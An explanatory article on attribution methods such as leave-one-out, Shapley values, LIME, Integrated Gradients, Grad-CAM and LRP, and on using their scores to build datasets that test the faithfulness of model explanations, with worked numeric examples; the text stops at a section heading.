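# Using attribution methods to build datasets of influential input regions for evaluating explanations

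## What the dataset contains and what it is meant to test

An attribution method helps explain a particular output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score meant to measure how much that part contributed to the output. These scores usually appear as a heatmap over a photograph or as shading behind the words of a sentence. Researchers can collect the highest-scoring parts of many inputs into a dataset and use it to judge other explanations of the same model, for instance by checking whether a second heatmap covers the same places or whether a written explanation mentions them.

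Two classifiers serve as examples here. ResNet-50 is an image network trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, and it returns a score for every kind of object it can recognise. BERT is a language model from 2018, trained further in this example to sort film reviews into positive and negative. It might return "negative" for the phrase "a sometimes tedious film".

Each network is a *target model*, meaning one whose outputs somebody wants to explain. An *input unit* is the smallest part of an input that receives its own score. In the photograph, it may be a pixel or a segment of neighbouring pixels. In the review, it may be a word or a token (one of the words or word fragments into which the model splits text). An *attribution score* estimates how much one input unit contributed to one chosen output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*,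 writes the scores for a text of n tokens as a list (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ estimates the importance of token i to the prediction.

An *influential region* is a group of input units included in the dataset because the *reference method*, the attribution method used to build the dataset, gives them high scores. In the film review, it might be the single word "tedious". According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), the most common selection rule is to take the k units with the highest scores. The *tested explanation* is the explanation that someone evaluates against the influential region.

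### One record

*Thermostat* (Feldhus, Schwarzenberg and Möller, 2021) is a collection of more than 200,000 explanations of language classifiers, which took over 10,000 GPU hours to compute. Each entry contains the input tokens, one attribution score per token, the correct label and the model's raw output for every class. Each subset's name gives the text source, model and attribution method, and a configuration file for each version contains the method's settings.

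A dataset of influential regions needs all of that, plus the region itself. For images, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a ten-item reporting checklist and fills it in for a ResNet-50 classifier. The table below combines that example with the film-review part of Thermostat. The last row is only illustrative.

| Field | Image classifier | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
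| Input | One photograph | One film review |
| Target model and version | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with the exact weights identified | BERT trained on film reviews, with the exact weights identified |
| Output explained | Raw score of the predicted class | Raw score of the predicted class |
| Reference method and settings | Integrated Gradients, 200 steps, starting from a blurred copy of the photograph | Integrated Gradients, settings in a versioned file |
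| Scores | One number per pixel | One number per token |
| Selected region | The top 5% of pixels | The top five tokens |

The output field is easy to forget, but a region has no definite meaning without a named output. If a photograph shows a dog beside a refrigerator, the pixels that raise the score for "dog" will mostly differ from those that raise the score for "refrigerator".

Leaving out the attribution method would be just as bad. In 2021, Feldhus and colleagues compared two popular methods, Integrated Gradients and LIME, on the BERT film-review classifier. The rank correlation between their scores (1 for identical orderings, 0 for no relation) was 0.026, and on a model for comparing sentences it was 0.103. Sarpong and Commey caution against taking such figures as proof that one of the methods is broken. Methods with different settings often compute different quantities, so their disagreement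 is hard to interpret until the output, the input units and the *baseline* (the value or input that stands for the absence of a unit) have been matched. A user can do this only if the record contains the settings.

### Three uses

The simplest use of the dataset is as an answer key for highlighted regions. An evaluator compares the stored region with the output of a second attribution method, or with a language model's list of the words that mattered. This comparison can only test what the key's format can express. Sun gives a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" matters because it occurs in both the claim and the evidence, a link that a list of separately scored tokens cannot represent.

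The records can also supply material for an explanation to describe in words. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (2022) had GPT-3.5 describe token scores from text classifiers. Human raters liked these descriptions best by far, but the descriptions did not report the numbers faithfully. A search procedure also built sentences from templates, which were faithful by design but less helpful to readers. Later systems constrain or check the explaining model more closely. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) gives the model a rule-based summary of the most influential tokens along with the heatmap, and *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) splits the written explanation into single claims and verifies each one.

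The dataset can test whether an explanation points to the right region, but not whether it correctly describes the evidence there. *TextCAM* (2025) points out that a heatmap shows where the evidence lies, not what it is. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) observes that masking a snake's scaly texture hides nearly the same pixels as masking its body. If one explanation credits the texture and another credits the body, the dataset can't show which is right.

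A third group of researchers uses attribution results as labels for training or testing a model that explains. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, had Tulu-2, a language model from 2023, classify short texts. They then scored each word w by blacking it out:

score(w) = p(prediction | full text) − p(prediction | text with w blacked out)

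The dataset treats the highest-scoring word in a text as the correct answer to which word mattered most. For "I hate waking up early", that word is "hate". The model was trained on 50,000 such examples, mixed with some of its original training data, and then asked to name the most important word in new texts. An explanation passed if hiding the named word changed the prediction. On a sentiment task, the pass rate rose from 12.0% to 30.0% for the smaller Tulu-2 model and from 14.0% to 25.5% for the larger one. On a news-topic task, the smaller model's pass rate fell from 24.8% to 19.9%.

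In a sample of 1,000 sentiment texts, the labels themselves passed the same test only 34.2% of the time for the smaller model and 30.4% for the larger, presumably because many predictions do not depend on any single word. Doi and colleagues call the labels "pseudo-faithful" because truly faithful explanations are unavailable as training data.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took their labels from a more direct comparison. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether Qwen3-8B's answer changed when the hint was missing. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these records predicted the outcome exactly in 83.4% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B with the same training did so in 58.1%, and Qwen3-8B without the training in 8.9%. The researchers always chose the hint as the region to test, so these labels do not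 depend on a scoring method having found the right words. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to reward a model for mentioning a feature if and only if the feature influenced its decision.

### What counts as a correct explanation

All these uses are meant to test *faithfulness*, which is how well an explanation matches what the target model relied on. *Plausibility* is how well an explanation matches what people think the model should rely on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, called it dangerous to conflate the two. They describe a text generator trained on explanations written by people. Its output will tend to be convincing because it learned from convincing text, but that output is not guaranteed to have any connection with how the target model reached its decision.

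In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues argue that if a model made the decision, the law requires those reasons to reflect what the model did. An applicant given a sensible-sounding reason that played no part in the decision would try to fix the wrong thing.

Explanations that match human judgment are not reliably faithful, and faithful ones do not reliably match human judgment. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) compared several classifiers and found that RoBERTa models closely matched the passages that people had marked, but often did poorly on a faithfulness measure based on circuits, the sub-networks inside a model that carry out a task. Several BERT models showed the opposite pattern. Common measures of faithfulness can also rank the same two explanations in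 opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues attribute this to choices that the definition of faithfulness leaves open, such as which changes to the input should count as a test.

"Ground truth", the usual name for the correct answers in a test, has two meanings here. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influenced the model's prediction. For example, in 2017 an image-recognition system turned out to be identifying horse pictures by a copyright tag that happened to appear on them. The horse makes the label "horse" correct, but the model relied on the tag. A heatmap of that model that highlights the horse is therefore wrong, and a dataset of influential regions has to record the tag.

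Thermostat includes a text example in which two language models, BERT and ELECTRA, classified whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it. The correct label for the pair was "contradiction", which the phrase "can be lost in an instant" clearly indicated. ELECTRA predicted this label, but BERT did not. Occlusion, an attribution method that hides parts of the input and measures the change in output, gave the phrase a much higher score for ELECTRA than for BERT. If those scores are right, no single set of marked words could serve as the answer key for explanations of both models.

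The general reason, according to *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023), is that nothing guarantees that a model has learned what the data contain. Tests that take their answer key from the data therefore assume that a model with the right answer reached it for the intended reason, as *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, points out. The review also repeats a recommendation to test only on inputs where the model is both correct and confident. That would exclude BERT's mistake above but not the copyright tag case, where the model was presumably both.

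### Why people cannot simply write the key

Annotators can't simply mark the words or image parts that matter to a model, though researchers have often argued as though they could. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 comparison of heatmaps for the phrase "used to be my favorite". The 2018 paper favored its own method because only that method marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative. A person would read the phrase that way, but the model may not have processed it that way.

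Ju and colleagues tested how far a model can depart from the way people read. They trained a BERT model on RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension exercises in which the model is given a document, a question and several answer options. It reached 65.7% accuracy. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the trained model kept its original prediction on 64.0% of samples (68.4% of those it had answered correctly and 55.4% of those it had answered incorrectly). In most of the unchanged cases, its confidence fell by less than 0.1.

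With four options, a model guessing at random would repeat its earlier answer about a quarter of the time, so 64.0% is high. An annotator would almost certainly mark the question as important. For many of these samples, a faithful explanation might give the question very little weight, and scoring against human annotations would then count that explanation as wrong. The result doesn't mean that BERT ignored questions altogether, since 36% of its predictions changed.

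Much stronger models can also answer multiple-choice questions surprisingly well without seeing the question, though apparently for different reasons. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer options from three benchmarks, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. The written reasoning of three of the models showed some shallow tricks, such as picking the "messiest" number, but more often the models recalled facts or tried to guess the missing question. On ARC, their guessed question matched the original 83% of the time when they answered correctly and 9% of the time when they answered wrongly.

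That weakens one reading of the earlier experiment. A model that succeeds without the question may be reconstructing it, and may well use the question when it has it. On ARC, the models did far better with the question than without it. But this still doesn't justify using human annotations as the answer key, because an annotator's marks show what a person would need, not whether a given model read the question, inferred it from the options or did neither.

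Ju and colleagues themselves give a reasonable defense of annotations. Many attribution methods don't use human annotations, so if their scores still agree with what people marked, the agreement plausibly comes from the target model's own reasoning and is some evidence for the method. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) still treats strong overlap with human annotations as a good indicator of sensible selections, and measures faithfulness separately.

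The reply seems right but incomplete. Agreement with human annotations mildly supports an attribution method, provided that its scores depend on the model and do not merely pick out conspicuous parts of the input. But disagreement provides almost no evidence, since the model may really have relied on something odd. Annotators also differ about which tokens to mark, as *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes, so their annotations are not a fixed standard.

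### The key is an explanation too

The remaining source for the answer key is the target model's own behaviour, which an attribution method is used to measure. But the method's output is itself an explanation. Ju and colleagues object that grading one attribution method against another measures how similar the two are rather than how faithful the tested one is. A tested explanation could score well because it shares the reference method's assumptions, which is called circular evaluation.

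There is also no easy way to look up the right answer. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that removing a feature from a natural photograph or text means replacing it with something else, and the altered input may be unlike anything in the model's training data. They therefore use synthetic data. Other researchers use planted features, which they put into the data or model so that the model's reliance on them is known.

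Li and colleagues encountered unreliable reference answers in a related task, describing in words what a model's internal features respond to. They trained explainers on reference descriptions produced by an automated procedure, then scored the explainers' descriptions and the reference descriptions by how well each predicted the features' activity. The trained explainer scored 45.1 out of 100 and the reference descriptions 43.3, which Li and colleagues attribute to noise in the reference. Scoring the explainer only by its agreement with the reference would have penalised it even where its descriptions were better. The same can happen with influential regions. When a tested explanation disagrees with the stored region, either may be wrong, and finding out which requires independent evidence about the stored region.

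## Computing how much each part of an input contributed

Before any attribution method runs, a researcher has to choose the output to explain, the input units and the baseline.

### Choosing the output

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(class c) = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Since the probabilities sum to one, a region can raise the probability of "dog" just by lowering the logit of "wolf". The same change in logits also has a smaller effect on a probability near one. Suppose there are only two classes and "dog" leads by 5 logits, which makes its probability 0.993. Removing a region that cuts the lead to 4 lowers the probability by only 0.011, while removing one that cuts a lead of 1 to 0 lowers it by 0.231.

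A researcher who wants to know why the model chose "dog" rather than "wolf" can explain the difference between the two logits. If a patch of fur adds 2 to both logits, its score is 2 for the "dog" logit and 0 for the difference.

A language model produces an output for every token it writes. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) explains the word that actually came next in a story. It uses the word's logit for gradient-based methods and its probability for a method that erases words. If the tokenizer split the word, the scores usually explain only its first token.

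For a whole answer, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, add up the log-probabilities of its tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

log P(answer | prompt) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The model generates an answer once, and the researcher then measures how probable those same tokens are under altered prompts. This probability depends on the exact wording, so it changes if an altered prompt makes the model more likely to write "It's Paris" than "Paris", even though the answer is the same.

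Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, offer three outputs to choose from: the logit of one word, the model's whole distribution over next words, or its confidence. For each token t they compute

influence(t) = ‖vᵀJₜ‖

where Jₜ describes how the model's final internal state responds to small changes in the token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it), and v picks out the aspect of the output to explain. In one text, the small 2024 model LLaMA-3.2 1B considered both "liberal" and "conservative" as descriptions of a person. The token "Columbia" had the most influence on the first word and "the South" on the second. The whole distribution suits tasks such as translation, where several next words may be about equally good and explaining just one of them would be arbitrary.

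### Choosing the units and the baseline

Small input units locate the evidence more precisely, but there are more of them to score. *Shapley in Context* (2026) scores the risk sections of company reports by heading. An average report has five headings, so there are only 2⁵ = 32 combinations to run through a language model, but the scores can't show which sentence under a heading mattered. Admoni and colleagues score tokens but leave out punctuation and formatting marks, which could otherwise take up places in the ranking.

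For photographs, researchers commonly use a black image, a grey image or a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline. A black baseline is a problem when the photograph contains black objects, because methods that multiply by the difference between a pixel and the baseline give black pixels a score of zero even if the model relies on them.

Text has no obvious equivalent of a grey image to use as a baseline. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four options for RoBERTa, a 2019 language model: zeros, the embedding of the mask token, the embedding of the padding token, and the average of all embeddings. The markers at the start and end of the text are kept unchanged in the baseline, so they receive no score.

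RoBERTa learned to fill in masked words, so a mask can reasonably stand in for missing information. Most chatbots learned only to predict the next token, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that such models never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing input. The paper's own model is trained on masked tokens, and the paper uses the mask as the baseline. For vision-language models, which take images and text together, *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) replaces the user's words with padding and the image with a black one, but keeps the chat template.

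Researchers can also average over many replacements, either drawn at random from the data or chosen to fit the parts of the input still visible. Sarpong and Commey warn that these two averages generally differ when features depend on one another, as neighbouring pixels and words nearly always do.

### An example with four regions

Suppose a model looks at four regions of an image, A, B, C and D, and computes

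f = 6 · max(a, b) + 3c − d

where a, b, c and d are the strengths of the evidence in the regions. A and B could be two views of the same dog, of which the model uses only the clearer one. C is further evidence for "dog", and D is evidence against it. In this image a = 1, b = 0.9, c = 1 and d = 1, so f = 6 + 3 − 1 = 8. The baseline sets all four to zero, where f = 0.

The scores therefore have a difference of 8 to account for. A method satisfies *completeness* if its scores always sum to exactly this difference:

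Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and φᵢ is the attribution score of unit i. For a set of baselines, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) replaces f(x′) with the average output over the set.

### Removing one region at a time

The simplest method, leave-one-out occlusion, replaces one unit with the baseline, runs the model again and records the loss:

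φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with unit i replaced)

Leave-one-out attribution measures how much the model's output would fall if each unit of the input alone were missing. For an input with n units, it takes n + 1 runs of the model.

- Without A, the model falls back on B: f = 6 · 0.9 + 3 − 1 = 7.4, so A scores 0.6.
- Without B, nothing changes, because A was already the larger: B scores 0.
- Without C, f = 6 − 1 = 5, so C scores 3.
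- Without D, f rises to 9, so D scores −1.

C gets the highest score. The dog contributes twice as much to the output as C does, but it appears twice, so removing either view has little effect. The scores sum to 2.6, far below 8.

The sum can also be too high. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives the example of a model that outputs 1 if two features are both present and 0 otherwise. Removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each feature scores 1 and the scores sum to 2.

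A researcher can also reverse the procedure, starting from the empty baseline and showing the model one region at a time. A alone gives 6, B alone gives 6 · 0.9 = 5.4, C alone gives 3 and D alone gives −1. A now ranks first and B second, and the scores add up to 13.4 because the sum counts the dog twice.

Applied to a prompt, leave-one-out raises the problem of what to put in the gap. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid a fixed baseline by averaging over every token that could have stood there:

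score(token) = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

To get the denominator, they put each token of the vocabulary in the gap and compute the probability of the original response. They then sum these probabilities, weighting each by how well the substitute fits the words before and after it. This keeps the prompt at its original length and favours plausible text, but the sum has one term for every token in the vocabulary, usually tens of thousands.

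A negative score means that the response would have been more probable, on average, with another token in that place. One prompt began with the label "Passage" and ended with a question. LLaMA-3.2 1B gave a muddled response, and the fragment "age" had a negative score. The response was more probable with a fragment that would fit the word "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", the response became more coherent.

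### Averaging over every combination

Leave-one-out undervalues A because B is always there to replace it, while showing A alone ignores B completely. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players, covers both situations and everything in between. It adds the units one at a time, notes how much each one changes the output when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders:

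φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of units that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of units in S, and v(S) is the output when only those units are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the units in which exactly the units in S come before i.

The amount A adds depends only on whether B has already been added. A adds 6 in the half of the orders where it comes before B, and 0.6 in the other half, where B has already raised the output by 5.4. A's score is the average, (6 + 0.6) / 2 = 3.3. B adds 5.4 if it comes before A and nothing if it comes after, so it scores 2.7. C always adds 3 and D always subtracts 1, so their scores are 3 and -1. The four scores sum to 8.

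The scores must add up to 8 because the steps in every order go from the empty baseline to the full input, so their changes total 8, and averaging over orders keeps that total. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies completeness and three other conditions: interchangeable units get equal scores, units that never change the payoff get zero, and when two payoffs are added together, each unit's scores are added too.

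The drawback is the cost. Exact values need 2ⁿ combinations, about a million for 20 units, and Sarpong and Commey consider anything beyond that generally infeasible. Researchers therefore sample. They can draw random orders and average the gains, though halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. KernelSHAP, a widely used alternative, draws random combinations and fits a sum of one score per unit to the outputs. A combination with m of the n units present has the weight

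w = (n − 1) / [ C(n, m) · m · (n − m) ]

where C(n, m) is the number of combinations of that size. With four regions, combinations of one or three regions have weight 1/4 and combinations of two have weight 1/8. The fit must match the output exactly for the empty baseline and the full input. If it used every combination, it would return the exact Shapley values. With a sample, it returns them exactly only in special cases, such as an output that is a plain sum of separate contributions, as *Shapley Values* (2025) shows. The sampling error therefore comes from units that interact, like A and B.

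*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) gives an idea of how much computation attribution takes for language models. It scored 100 adjectives with KernelSHAP, using 200 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations for each of 285 questions. With five models and two follow-up experiments, this took about 1.4 million model calls. The sample was large enough to detect the adjectives with big effects. A dataset of influential regions also requires ranking regions correctly near the cut-off, where scores may be close together and a small sample is much less reliable.

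Another difficulty is that language models usually pick words partly at random. In the Shapley sum, each intermediate combination appears once as the "after" of one step and once as the "before" of the next, and the two cancel only if the model gives the same answer both times. Naudot and colleagues show that completeness is no longer guaranteed when the answers differ. They fix this by storing the first answer to each combination and reusing it. They also tried a version that needs less computation because it computes Shapley values within a small sliding window of neighbouring units, but it can break completeness even when the model is deterministic.

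*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies Shapley values to single keywords in an answer, such as a year or a name. It scores the context tokens through a nearest-neighbour search in a precomputed store, so the scores depend on how well that search approximates the language model.

### Fitting a simpler model nearby

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, also switches random groups of units off and records the outputs. It then looks for a simple formula g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ, in which zᵢ is 1 if unit i is present and 0 if it's absent, by minimising

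Σ_z π(z) · [ f(input with mask z) − g(z) ]² + a penalty for complexity

The weight π(z) is larger for masks that leave the input nearly intact. The scores φᵢ describe how much each unit matters for inputs close to the original, and the researcher decides how close they must be.

This decision can change the winner. Suppose LIME keeps each of the four regions with probability p, takes a very large sample and weights all masks equally with no penalty. The fitted score of A is then its average gain, 0.6 when B is present and 6 when it isn't:

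φ_A = 0.6p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 5.4p

B scores 5.4(1 − p), and C and D score 3 and −1 as before. At p = 0.5 the scores equal the Shapley values, and A is narrowly ahead of C. C overtakes A once p exceeds 5/9. At p = 0.9, where most masks hide little or nothing, A falls to 1.14 and B to 0.54, and C is far ahead. These four scores sum to 3.68, so LIME doesn't satisfy completeness in general.

Admoni and colleagues used 500 masks per text, with the padding token as the baseline and the log-probability of the whole answer as the output. They scored more than 85,000 multiple-choice decisions by two Llama models from 2024 and 428,000 written explanations of those decisions. They chose LIME in large part because it takes less computation than Shapley values, which an earlier study had used on only about 100 examples.

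### Following the gradient

If the researcher has access to the inside of the model, there's no need to remove anything. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ states how fast the output changes when unit i changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network gives it for all units at once. *Gradient × input* multiplies it by the unit's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In the example, a slight increase in a raises the output by six times as much. A slight increase in b doesn't change the output, because b is still smaller than a. The scores are 1 · 6 = 6 for A, 0.9 · 0 = 0 for B, 3 for C and −1 for D.

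The gradient describes the model only near the input, where the output may have levelled off. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Increasing x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but gradient × input is only 0.034 because the curve is almost flat at x = 1.

Integrated Gradients deals with this by moving from the baseline to the input in a straight line and averaging the gradient along the way:

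φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

Integrated Gradients measures how much of the total change in the output comes through unit i as all units move together in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. At each point on this line, the change in the output is the sum of the changes due to the individual units. The attributions therefore add up to f(x) − f(x′), which makes the method complete.

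In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. For the curve above, taking the gradient at the end of each step gives 0.034 with one step, 0.715 with eight and 0.981 with 200. Taking it in the middle of each step gives 0.977 with eight steps. Sarpong and Commey put the usual number between 20 and 300. Admoni and colleagues used 25, and *Real Images, Worse Judgments* used 8. Completeness provides a check, because the steps are too coarse if the scores don't sum to roughly f(x) − f(x′).

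For the four regions with a baseline of zero, the strengths along the line are α, 0.9α, α and α. Because a is larger than b along the whole line, the gradient is always 6 for A and 0 for B. The scores are 6, 0, 3 and −1, the same as for gradient × input. B gets no credit, although it would have produced 5.4 by itself. If B's strength had been 1.01 instead of 0.9, B would have scored 6.06 and A 0, though their Shapley values would have been almost equal.

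The choice of baseline matters as much as the path. Sarpong and Commey use the model f = x₁ · x₂ at the point (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), both features increase together and each gets ½. From the baseline (1, 0), only the second feature changes, so it gets 1 and the first gets 0. Both attributions are complete and correct for their baselines.

For text, the line runs through the space of embeddings, and a token's score is the sum over all the numbers in its embedding. Most points on the line don't correspond to any word, which may be one reason why Integrated Gradients doesn't reliably outperform gradient × input on language models, even though gradient × input needs less computation. Liu and colleagues tested both on six small models from 2024 and 2025 by replacing the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and measuring the average fall in the log-probability of the correct next token.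 Gradient × input did better on Gemma-3 1B when the task was to predict the last word of a passage, with a fall of 1.56 compared with 0.69 for Integrated Gradients. The two methods did about equally well on the Qwen2.5 models, and Integrated Gradients did better on a translation task with Gemma-3 4B, by 1.34 to 1.17. *GrAInS* (2025) found Integrated Gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried, on both language and vision-language models. The ranking seems to depend on the model, the task and the baseline, so a dataset builder can't assume that the more sophisticated formula will work better.

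### The four results side by side

| Method | What it measures | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Loss if only this region is missing | 0.6 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 2.6 |
| Each region alone | Output from this region by itself | 6 | 5.4 | 3 | −1 | 13.4 |
| Shapley values | Average gain over all orders of adding regions | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | Change through this region as all grow together | 6 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 8 |

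A dataset that stores only the most influential region would store C if its reference method were leave-one-out, because removing C would reduce the model's output the most. With any of the other methods, it would store A, which is part of the evidence that contributes most.

All four agree on C and D, whose contributions don't depend on what else is present. They differ only on A and B, which can replace each other. Photographs and texts contain many such duplicates, for instance a name that occurs five times in an article.

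Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy completeness, and the methods in the first two rows don't. Gradient × input also sums to 8 here, although Sarpong and Commey call it complete only for linear models. That condition is slightly too strict, because gradient × input is also complete when doubling all the inputs always doubles the output, as it does in this example. It isn't complete for the curve that levels off, where the score was 0.034 instead of 0.993.

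Completeness is useful for checking a computation, but it doesn't determine which scores are right. For example, the two complete methods in the table score B at 2.7 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that complete methods of a common type can do no better than guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour.

### Heatmaps from inside the network

Grad-CAM, which is popular for images, doesn't score pixels directly. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 contains layers of *feature maps*, coarse grids that each record where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the maps Aᵏ of a late layer and computes

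weight of map k = average over the grid of ∂f/∂Aᵏ

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ weight of map k × Aᵏ)

A map gets a large weight if more of its pattern would raise the score of the chosen class. The method adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. The resulting heatmap shows where the layer detected patterns that favour the class. The last grid of ResNet-50 is usually 7 by 7, so each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Any finer detail in the enlarged heatmap is only interpolation. The scores aren't complete, and setting negative values to zero removes evidence against the class, such as region D.

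Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as tokens, have no feature maps of this kind. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several quantities that could replace them, including the attention weights and the patch tokens before or after a layer's attention step, where tokens exchange information. In later layers, information from different patches is so mixed that a token may no longer represent its own patch. Wall and colleagues found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, most of which don't fully explain how they do so. For others to reproduce the regions in a dataset, its settings must therefore specify the layer, the quantity and the way of turning tokens back into a grid, as well as naming Grad-CAM.

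The method needs further changes for models that write about images. Each word these models generate has its own heatmap, and activity left over from earlier words can show up in the maps of later ones. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates and removes this interference. *Diffusion-CAM* (2026) adapts the method to models that fill in a whole text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. It has to select a round as well as a layer, and it accepts only rounds in which all the image tokens are still present.

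*Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts with the output value and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this down to the input. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they get 6 and 2. Each unit's score measures how much of the output value traces back to it under the chosen rules. No relevance should be lost between layers, so the input scores should sum to the output.

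Transformers make this harder because they multiply attention weights by token contents, and the rules must divide the credit between the two. The AttnLRP rules assign relevance to both factors, while the CP-LRP rules treat the attention weights as fixed and pass all the relevance to the contents. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that normalisation layers also need new rules. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes the AttnLRP rules as conserving relevance locally, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies them to vision-language models. But when *HiLRP* (2026) measured the totals in vision transformers, 0.29 of the relevance remained under AttnLRP, compared with 0.82 under CP-LRP. AttnLRP still located objects better on one of the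 models. A dataset builder who needs complete scores should therefore check their sum rather than assume that an LRP method conserves relevance.

### Ranking image and text together

A vision-language model may base its answer on part of the image, a word in the question or its own earlier reasoning. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) ranks image regions for any chosen set of output tokens by adding regions greedily. It also tracks how much each token depends on the image rather than on the model's expectations about language.

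Ranking image patches and words together is harder. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that existing methods rank text highest. When a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, two of these methods had no image patches among their top ten tokens, which included answer letters and punctuation.

Direct scores can miss important visual evidence, partly because it often reaches the answer through the model's written reasoning. In another example, the important evidence was an officer's cap, and the model had written words such as "wearing" and "badge" before answering. Direct scores ranked the cap 164th of 176 patches. Following the single strongest path through the reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd.

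Yuan and colleagues then rescale the image scores. They replace all image tokens with padding and record the drop D(image) in the log-probability of the whole response, and do the same for the text and for both together. A Shapley value with just two players divides the joint drop:

image share = ½ [ D(image) + D(both) − D(text) ]

If the drops were 2 for the image, 5 for the text and 6 for both, the image would get 1.5 and the text 4.5, so the total image score would become a third of the total text score.

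In tests on six benchmarks, the resulting rankings did better than those of seven other methods. Removing the top-ranked tokens lowered the response's probability faster, and restoring them raised it faster. Some of this advantage arises because the tests and the rescaling both measure how probable the response remains after tokens are removed. The split also depends on using padding to represent a missing image, and the model may not interpret padding that way. The rescaling preserves the order within the image and within the text, so it changes a stored region only if the dataset selects patches and words from one common list.

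## Testing the scoring method where the answer is known

In the worked example, each method scored the four regions differently, and an ordinary photograph gives no way to tell which scores to trust. Researchers therefore test attribution methods on cases they have set up so that they know what the model relied on. Anyone choosing a reference method can do the same before applying it to thousands of ordinary inputs. These tests support different conclusions about a heatmap, because some show that the model used a certain feature and others show that it couldn't have used a certain region.

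### Randomising the weights

The quickest check needs no special data. A researcher computes a heatmap for a trained network, replaces the weights with random numbers and computes the heatmap again. Adebayo and colleagues ran this check in 2018, and some methods produced maps that looked identical before and after (Yang and Kim, 2019, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*). Those maps can't describe what the network had learned, because replacing the weights removed everything it had learned.

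A useless method can still pass this check. For example, a method that multiplied every pixel by an arbitrary weight from the first layer would produce a new map when the weights changed, but neither map would mean anything. A failure isn't completely conclusive either. A random network still computes its output from the image and may respond to strong edges, so accurate maps for the trained and random networks could share some outlines. The check is good for discarding methods whose maps barely depend on the model. To find out whether the remaining methods pick the right pixels, the experimenter needs a model whose important pixels are already known.

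### Making a planted feature the only clue

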